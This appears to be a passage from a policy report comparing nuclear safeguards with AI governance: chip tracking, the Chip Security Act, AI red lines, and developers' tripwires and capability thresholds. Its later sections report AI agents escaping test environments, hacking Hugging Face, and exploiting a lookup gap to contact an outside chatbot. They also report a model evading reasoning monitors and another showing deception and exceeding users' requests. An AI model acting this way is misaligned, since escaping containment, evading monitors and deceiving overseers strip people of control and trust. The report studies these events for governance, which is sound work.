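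*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a more guarded conclusion in September 2026. Its researchers expect signal checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but not trivial cost. They warn that the method's serious shortcomings have had too little attention, and want physical inspections to follow up the leads. They also recommend making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. That record would serve the same purpose as the book inventory at a nuclear plant. Without it, nobody could tell whether a chip located in Malaysia by its signal was supposed to be there.

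Building the record would be laborious. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how employees used to follow chips from the factory to their destination and account for every sealed crate, but nobody can do that for millions of chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The proposal nearest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from that July, listed acceptable methods, including allowing "periodic on-site audits or inventories", certifying that all of a company's chips were "accounted for", and using signal checks. These phrases resemble nuclear accounting, but they are also ordinary inventory terms, and the draft has no material balance. Its purpose is to find out whether particular chips have gone to a forbidden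 country.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the chip security bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) connects the two events. By July, the bill's supporters expected it to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the chip measure in the final law, with a text due in December.

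Nvidia and its trade association apparently disagree about whether the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The claim rests on Foster's account of the conversation, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

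Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the bill with nuclear inspections. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the committee's version allows "periodic" audits without requiring random or short-notice ones, so an owner could prepare for each visit. Rehman also objects that the bill makes audits only one of several options and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose any requirement. The point about notice is sound, because the IAEA does use random inspections at short notice, and a data centre could borrow chips for a day to replace those it had sold, as a nuclear operator might borrow fuel from another plant.

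A larger difference is who keeps the accounts. Under comprehensive IAEA safeguards, the state does. In the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters of the bill present it as much lighter, because companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they found evidence of diversion. The bill also rules out any kill switch. These limits protect customers' privacy and probably help the bill's chances in Congress. But because companies would keep the data, no official would have a total to compare with the number of chips sold.

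### Uranium, centrifuges and chips

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the most careful comparison of compute with uranium, likening training a model to enriching uranium because both are slow and expensive and need equipment that few companies can make. Chips may even be easier to control in this respect, because some steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company, while the dual-use goods restricted by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues therefore think that serial numbers, tamper-proofing and inspections could work for chips much as they do for nuclear material.

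They also correct their own analogy. A chip does the processing, so it corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. Data corresponds to the uranium, and a data centre to the enrichment plant. The 290 days above are then closer to what nuclear analysts call "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon, than to a material balance. Breakout time depends on how many machines a state has and how fast they run. A register of chips gives their number and, if it records the models, most of the information needed about their speed.

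Other parts of the comparison fail. Chips are not radioactive, so customs officers cannot detect them at a port as they might plutonium, and inspectors cannot identify them by measuring emissions. Even counting the chips in a data centre might expose information that the owner has good reason to keep private. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge these limits but still regard nuclear governance as proof that institutions can control a dangerous and useful technology worldwide.

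Copied model weights are a harder problem for this kind of accounting, because the original stays in place and an inventory would not reveal the theft. Sastry and colleagues point out that stolen bomb designs have rarely been enough to give anyone a bomb, because the thief still needs the nuclear material. Someone who obtains stolen or published weights doesn't have to train the model, and running it takes far less computing power than training it. With a copy of a finished model, the owner of the 10,000 missing chips could run it on the first day instead of spending 290 days training one.

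The thresholds in the 2023 order, the AI Act and SB 53 count the computation used to develop a model but not the computation used to answer users. Yet many current models do better on hard problems when they compute for longer, and a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. A model just under a threshold may therefore achieve more when run with enough computation than a larger one run with little. Lawmakers could count this computation as well, but the total would depend mostly on how popular a product was.

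### Chips that stay where they are

A location check also fails when the chip never moves, because it doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in a Singapore data centre. It might be running services for an American company or be part of a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. The register would list the same correct location in both cases. Nuclear accountants have never had this problem, because nobody can use plutonium remotely.

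American officials addressed renting directly in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It exempts systems that only recommend products or posts. It also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

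The word "significant" is the closest any of these texts comes to the IAEA's phrase, but it is too common to prove a connection. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the Diffusion rule used for its export quotas. That is about 760 of the chips on which those quotas were based. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a leading model on what they rent. The rule treats data centres that share work as one, to stop a customer from dividing its order among connected sites. The firm advises clients to comment on the threshold before the consultation closes in January 2027.

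The rule still relies on what exporters and data centres know about their customers, since BIS does not measure how the chips are used. In the corresponding nuclear case, a state secretly produces material at a plant it has declared, for instance by putting hidden uranium into a reactor to make plutonium. The IAEA calls this "misuse" and distinguishes it from diversion. A chip register is designed to detect diversion, but training a forbidden model on registered chips would be misuse, and an inspector would need evidence of what the chips had computed to detect it.

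## Red lines as agreed prohibitions

Campaigners and scientists call prohibitions on AI "red lines", and they often cite nuclear treaties as proof that rivals can agree on them. Documents about AI use the phrase for legal bans, limits on what a model may do, and conditions that a supplier places on a customer.

### An oil map and a cartoon bomb

The term "red line" is usually traced to 1928, when European and American oil companies agreed how to share the Turkish Petroleum Company. Each partner promised not to seek oil on its own in the former Ottoman Empire. Nobody was certain where the empire's borders had been, so Calouste Gulbenkian, an Armenian businessman with a 5% share, supposedly drew them on a map in red pencil. Although the pencil may be a legend, the companies did sign the Red Line Agreement, and its line marked the area covered by their promise to one another.

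By the 1970s diplomats were using the phrase "red line" for threats. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, said in 1975 that Washington had drawn a red line for the Arab countries by making clear that it would not sacrifice Israel to win their support. American officials applied the phrase to North Korea's removal of fuel from a reactor in 1994, and President Barack Obama applied it to chemical weapons in Syria in August 2012.

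In September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line below the fuse. The line marked the point just before Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to start the last stage of making a bomb. He chose enrichment because enrichment plants were the one part of the programme that outsiders could reliably see and attack.

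Netanyahu's speech may be why "red line" sounds nuclear to many people, but the earlier uses were about oil and Middle Eastern politics, and the NPT does not contain the phrase. In AI documents, it is at most a borrowing from diplomacy in general. Netanyahu's line is still a useful standard because it had nearly everything a working red line needs. Others could define the act, see it happening and guess the consequence, which at least one government seemed willing to impose.

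### Bans in European law

Europeans were arguing about red lines for AI well before ChatGPT. In 2018 the European Commission appointed an expert group to write ethics guidelines. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had the job of drafting red lines, and his candidates included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Metzinger complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that industry members had wanted the term removed, and that the finished guidelines used the phrase "critical concerns" instead. In January 2021 about sixty civil-society organisations wrote to the Commission asking for red lines in its planned AI law.

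Some of the proposed red lines have become law in the EU. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned certain "prohibited AI practices", including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the bulk scraping of photographs to build face-recognition databases. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not scan faces in public in real time, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack. A ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of people began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

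The EU AI Act's bans come closer to working red lines than anything else in AI policy. Lawyers will argue over what counts as harmful manipulation, but it is fairly clear what counts as software that reads emotions in an office. National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Violations are harder to detect, because an employer can run the software on its own computers, so regulators will probably depend on complaints from staff. The Act also excludes military and national-security uses, which are the subject of most of the nuclear comparisons.

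### Five prohibitions from Beijing

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, proposed a different sort of red line, on the behaviour of the models themselves. The 24 people who signed the statement in Beijing included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*. They then presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

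IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five prohibitions. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. The fifth prohibition protects the other four by forbidding systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross a line.

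The Beijing statement draws more on nuclear history than the phrase "red lines" does. It says that coordination during the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", and it asks governments to prevent the "proliferation of the most dangerous technologies" while giving everyone broad access to AI's benefits. Like the NPT and *Chips for Peace*, it combines nonproliferation with shared benefits. For enforcement, the signatories wanted governments to register large models and training runs. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets, a harsher penalty than any the IAEA can impose by itself.

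### The Global Call and its deadline

On 22 September 2025 the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. It began with about 200 prominent signatories and now has more than 300, along with over 90 organisations but no governments. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the chemical weapons inspectorate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, while the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company.

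The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign defines red lines as "specific prohibitions" but endorses none. It offers only examples, which range from AI control of nuclear launches to chatbots that pretend to be human. Leaving the list open probably kept the coalition together, but it also meant that ministers who agreed with the Call had no text to sign.

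The organisers' timetable was more modest than the Call's. They hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or willing states would issue a joint statement to start them. They had also hoped governments would endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

| Date | Text | Backers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
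| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Wider access to AI, skills and economic growth |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body |
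| November 2026 | Paris Declaration | Leaders of nine countries, and nine companies | Common evaluation, incident reporting and means of shutting models down |

Neither summit text contained the kind of prohibitions the campaign wanted. The September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), was firmer. It refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports its demand for mandatory tests. However, a testing requirement does not by itself set a red line, because someone still has to decide which results are unacceptable.

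The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 came nearest to the Global Call in one respect. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down models within their control, even during training. One of the campaign's examples was a ban on models that nobody can shut down, which the declaration turned into a duty to install a shutdown mechanism. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Britain, Japan and France signed the declaration, but the United States, China and Google did not.

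At the UN Security Council that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the same meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which shows that Washington would accept a limited agreement with its main rival.

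A General Assembly resolution by 31 December looks very unlikely. On 25 November a UN committee approved a much milder draft, on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, so the vote is a poor measure of opposition to red lines. But the draft's supporters had no consensus even on who should hold the discussion. The leading AI companies are now asking for more than governments have agreed to. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

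### Could anyone enforce a ban on self-replication?

One of the listed prohibitions, in IDAIS's version, would require that no AI system "be able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and help. This forbids an ability, which is harder to determine than an act. Any program that can reach a model's weights and rent a server can copy the model, so whether a model is "able" to do so depends as much on its developer's access controls as on the model's skill.

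It is also unclear what counts as "approval", for example whether an engineer who tells an AI agent to run as many copies of itself as a job needs has approved every copy. The version in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* requires "explicit human authorization" but not human assistance, and it covers only significant improvements. It would therefore allow a model to retrain itself with its developer's permission but without human help, which the Beijing rule prohibits.

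Researchers have disagreed about whether models have crossed the red line of self-replication. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, which reported that two downloadable models had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 RepliBench tests were harder and also covered obtaining money and computers and surviving attempts at removal. The institute found that models could do many of the component tasks but could not yet complete the whole process. Today's models are far more capable than those in either study, but the disagreement was partly about what "replicate" means, which greater capability will not resolve.

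A breach would also be hard to detect. Copying leaves traces in the developer's records, but an outsider would need access to them, and a model able to escape might also be able to alter them. No consequences followed the Fudan result because nobody had agreed on any.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation, which cites a UN scientific panel. Whether the agents violated an agreed prohibition depends on its wording, even though most people would say they had crossed some line. Escaping and hacking are not the same as self-replication, and the Beijing prohibition on cyberattacks applies only if the attack causes "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". None of the red-line texts appoints anyone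 to decide whether a prohibition has been violated.

A narrower rule would work better. Governments could forbid developers from letting a model start a copy of itself on any unregistered machine. Inspectors could define that act and look for it, and a regulator could fine the developer. The rule would not cover a model that improved itself on registered machines, which may be the greater danger, but inspectors could at least tell when a developer had broken it.

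### A supplier's condition on a customer

Anthropic tried to set red lines by contract. The company had an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the model for any lawful purpose and refused to let a supplier restrict that use.

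The dispute escalated on 27 February 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of its products in military work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to hold to the restrictions Anthropic had sought.

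Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because officials had used two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

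Anthropic's conditions were reasonably specific, and the company was willing to lose a large customer over them. But it would have had trouble detecting a breach, since an army has no reason to show a supplier what it does on classified networks. A deeper problem is that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A supplier needs some control over its product to enforce a condition after delivery, so by this reasoning the means of enforcing the red line became grounds for excluding the supplier.

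Nuclear suppliers routinely impose conditions on customers, but the supplier's government backs those conditions and the buyer is usually abroad. Anthropic, a private company, was trying to restrain its own government, which could punish it and buy from a competitor. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists Anthropic's refusal among its signs of progress. The refusal showed that a company would accept a serious loss to keep a red line, but the result gives other suppliers a strong reason not to try the same. This contract could not settle the larger question of how much power a government should have over developers.

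### Vague lines and early promises

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument against vague red lines in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A child told not to go in the water will sit on the bank and put his feet in, then stand up and wade a little deeper, and the parent never has an obvious moment to act. AI developers could treat a ban on "significant" self-improvement the same way, by having each new model do slightly more of the work on its successor. Whoever draws such a line also loses credibility when others cross it without consequence, as Obama did after the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013.

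A precise line also shows everyone how far they can go without crossing it, which is a weakness. In the year after Netanyahu's speech, Iran kept its stock of medium-enriched uranium below the level he had indicated but installed more centrifuges, which would have let it move faster later. The line still partly succeeded, because Iran held back on the thing he had named. It could hardly have done so if he had only warned against "dangerous progress".

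Supporters of early red lines reply that a shared prohibition can change behaviour before anyone can enforce it. Obama said in 2013 that the world had set the line on chemical weapons by signing a treaty against them. Under threat of American strikes, Syria joined that treaty and gave up a large declared stockpile, though it later used chemical weapons again. The UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning has no enforcement and passed on a divided vote, yet no one is confirmed to have cloned a person. The Soviet Union, however, signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme.

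Whether a red line holds without enforcement depends mostly on how much the parties want to cross it. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check the other's command system, but neither leader has much reason to give a machine that power, so the promise may well last without inspectors. Governments, at least, also have little reason to break Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, although the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any method. A ban on AI self-improvement would be much harder to sustain, because the leading developers are competing to automate their own research. Under an unenforced promise, each would have to give up an advantage without knowing whether the others had done the same.

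## Tripwires and capability thresholds

Most of the red lines that campaigners and scientists proposed for AI did not specify who would respond to a violation, or how. A tripwire is meant to settle this in advance by tying a particular response to a particular event, so that acting doesn't depend on anyone's resolve at the time. Writers on AI policy often describe developers' capability thresholds as tripwires. The description fits some of the mechanisms that OpenAI built in 2026, but it fits the safety frameworks much less well, because the developers who wrote them can change them.

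### From Berlin to *Superintelligence*

A tripwire was originally a low wire that set off a flare or a mine when somebody walked into it. Cold War strategists used the word for small garrisons, such as the few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin, who could not have stopped the Soviet army. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling asked what use these soldiers were and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war, which might then have become nuclear. The garrison therefore made Soviet leaders take seriously a threat they might otherwise have dismissed.

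The response was never automatic, since a president could still have chosen to negotiate. Some political scientists doubt that such forces deter much. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue that an attacker who expects a quick victory may not be deterred by a force too small to prevent it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word differently in *Superintelligence* (2014). His tripwires are mechanisms that test an AI system, perhaps secretly, and shut it down if they detect signs of danger. One example is a port that looks like an internet connection but is an off switch, so a system that tries to escape through it shuts itself down. This trap works best when it is hidden from the system, whereas the Berlin garrison was useless unless Soviet leaders knew about it. Software developers use the word much as Bostrom does. In OpenAI's toolkit for building AI agents,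 a "tripwire" stops a run when a check on the agent's input or output fails.

Neither the military meaning of "tripwire" nor Bostrom's comes from the NPT or IAEA inspections. The military meaning belongs to nuclear strategy, which is about threatening an enemy, and Bostrom's is closer to a circuit breaker.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did the most to bring the word "tripwire" into AI policy, with two papers for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. The first, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Karnofsky thought that people who disagreed about whether a danger was near could still agree on what to do if it arrived. For example,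 someone who is sure that no model will ever help a novice build a biological weapon gives up little by promising to delay any model that could.

His second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed candidates for the "if", which he called tripwires because each would trigger the need for costly protections. He also looked for tests hard enough that a developer could presume a model lacked the capability if it failed them.

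Developers had begun making such promises a year before Karnofsky's papers. In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The following month, the UK government asked developers in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* to specify risk thresholds and protections in advance, and to be prepared to pause if the protections were missing. At Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of the companies' policies.

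"Threshold" is the usual official word, used in the British guidance, the Seoul commitments and California's SB 53. Anthropic has written of "Capability Thresholds", OpenAI of "High" and "Critical" capability, and Google DeepMind of "critical capability levels". "Tripwire" is mainly a commentator's word for these arrangements. "Threshold" is also more accurate, since it marks only a level, while "tripwire" implies that something will happen when a model reaches it.

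### Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time, to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the release of a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it requires them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

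On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that staff had concluded the night before that they "cannot rule out" this level. OpenAI acted before it was sure, as Anthropic had with its CBRN threshold in 2025. This gave it a safety margin, though nobody had quantified it.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model later scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, staff built a new test from 20 recent serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also escaped from a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

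The company meanwhile strengthened its protections by isolating the environments where Astra ran, encrypting saved copies of the model and monitoring everything Astra did with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computation needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

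OpenAI's leaders, who have the final say under the framework, released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

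The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, and the delay was expensive. But OpenAI was still deciding what a Critical model needed while trying to meet those needs, so nobody outside the company could have worked out in July how long the delay should last. The evidence at release was also mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra respected security limits better than Sol but could sometimes evade the monitors that read its written reasoning when testers told it to. OpenAI had to judge whether better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring, which it could not do from the definition of Critical alone.

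### Margins and consequences at the other companies

Anthropic's first policy set a numerical safety margin in "effective compute", the computation used in training adjusted for better algorithms. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the warning tests were meant to trigger at about a sixth of the level at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be at only about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

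The sixfold margin was hard to establish in practice. In a record of revisions, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish it, and that the company could not predict such a margin with confidence using the techniques it had in 2024. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and thought the added risk was minimal.

Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, uses "alert thresholds" for the same purpose. A model is supposed to reach these thresholds in early-warning tests before it reaches a critical capability level. The company then draws up a response plan, which "may" include pausing deployment or further development, so reaching a critical capability level guarantees a review but not a pause.

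Anthropic no longer promises a halt in the way it did in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centers on published safety goals and Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review. The policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix contains commitments related to competitors.

### Three years of revisions

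Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OpenAI replaced its framework once, in April 2025. In August 2026 it said it would revise the framework again, but it had apparently not published a new version by early December.

| Date | Change | Effect | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests every six months instead of every three | Looser | To avoid rushed, poorer tests |
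| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a CBRN threshold for help to state programmes and divides its threshold for AI research in two | Tighter | To clarify when it needs stronger protections |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Removes a trigger | Persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm |
| April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser | The rival's release could change the overall risk |
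| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | Looser | Anthropic called the revision minor |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy and drops the original commitment to pause | Removes a consequence | Thresholds had proved ambiguous, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone |
| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review | Tighter | To formalise the trust's oversight |
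| August 2026 | OpenAI expects staff to pause work if they cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes | Tighter | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber abilities |

In May 2025, Anthropic slightly narrowed the security standard eight days before it first activated the ASL-3 protections. The old standard may have been unrealistic, because few companies can stop a skilled employee who is determined to steal from them. Even so, relaxing a requirement just before it applies gives outsiders good reason to doubt the company's other requirements.

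OpenAI removed the persuasion category from version 2.0 of its Preparedness Framework. The first version had rated a model as Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. The company said this risk fell outside its definition of severe harm and that it would handle persuasion elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*) replied that society would have to deal with some aspects of persuasion, but that this did not excuse the company, because a model with the ability OpenAI had described would be dangerous by almost any definition.

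The clause about rivals drew more attention, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had actually changed, acknowledge any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the framework generally does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

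Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 went furthest. Two weeks earlier, the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling that out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also argued that a single developer could not meet the strictest requirements without action by the rest of the industry. A clarification in April added that Anthropic, like any company, remained free to pause development even where the policy did not require it.

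Companies have generally loosened their promises to stop and added more monitoring and reporting, but some of their revisions are stricter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of Anthropic's board, can now also approve the choice of outside reviewers, which gives people other than management a role in the process. OpenAI has adopted firmer rules for its daily research.

### Two decisions in September 2026

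On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was working on a training task that involved searching for information. Its environment was supposed to restrict internet access, but the agent found a gap in the system that looks up web addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job was not stopped for two and a half hours. The kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

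The 30-minute rule from August was a fixed trigger for stopping the job. If the alert was of the highest priority, staff should have paused the agent's work in well under an hour, but they took more than twice that long. The eleven-day pause went beyond the August rule, which applied only to the activity that had raised the alert. No published threshold required OpenAI to stop work on all its strongest models, so the company's managers must have judged the pause necessary. A fixed trigger would have left little doubt about the cause, but public accounts differ. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to the escape of 20 September, whereas KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects it with a different episode.

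The second decision became public on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond users' requests without checking with them.

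None of the framework's capability thresholds explains this decision. OpenAI had just released a Critical model, so greater cyber ability alone would not have stopped the release of another. The framework also has no level for deception. The company had raised its alignment standards over the summer and required models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them, so Jain's "bar" may have been a set of scores fixed in advance. OpenAI had not published the passing mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed a set test or worried its testers.

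Both decisions are evidence that a developer will accept delay even when no tripwire requires it. They are weaker evidence of what the developer will do next time, because the people who make the next decision need not follow the same reasoning.

### Who can move the wire

Washington used the Berlin garrison to limit its own choices in order to influence Moscow, and if deterrence worked, the tripwire would never be triggered. An AI developer sets a capability threshold to restrain itself, and it expects to reach that threshold because it is trying to build more capable models. Its commitment will probably be tested when it has a valuable product nearly finished and competitors close behind.

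The United States could have withdrawn its soldiers from Berlin, but only publicly and with great damage to its alliances. Anthropic ended its commitment to pause by publishing a new version of a document, which hurt its reputation somewhat but did not require the agreement of any ally or regulator.

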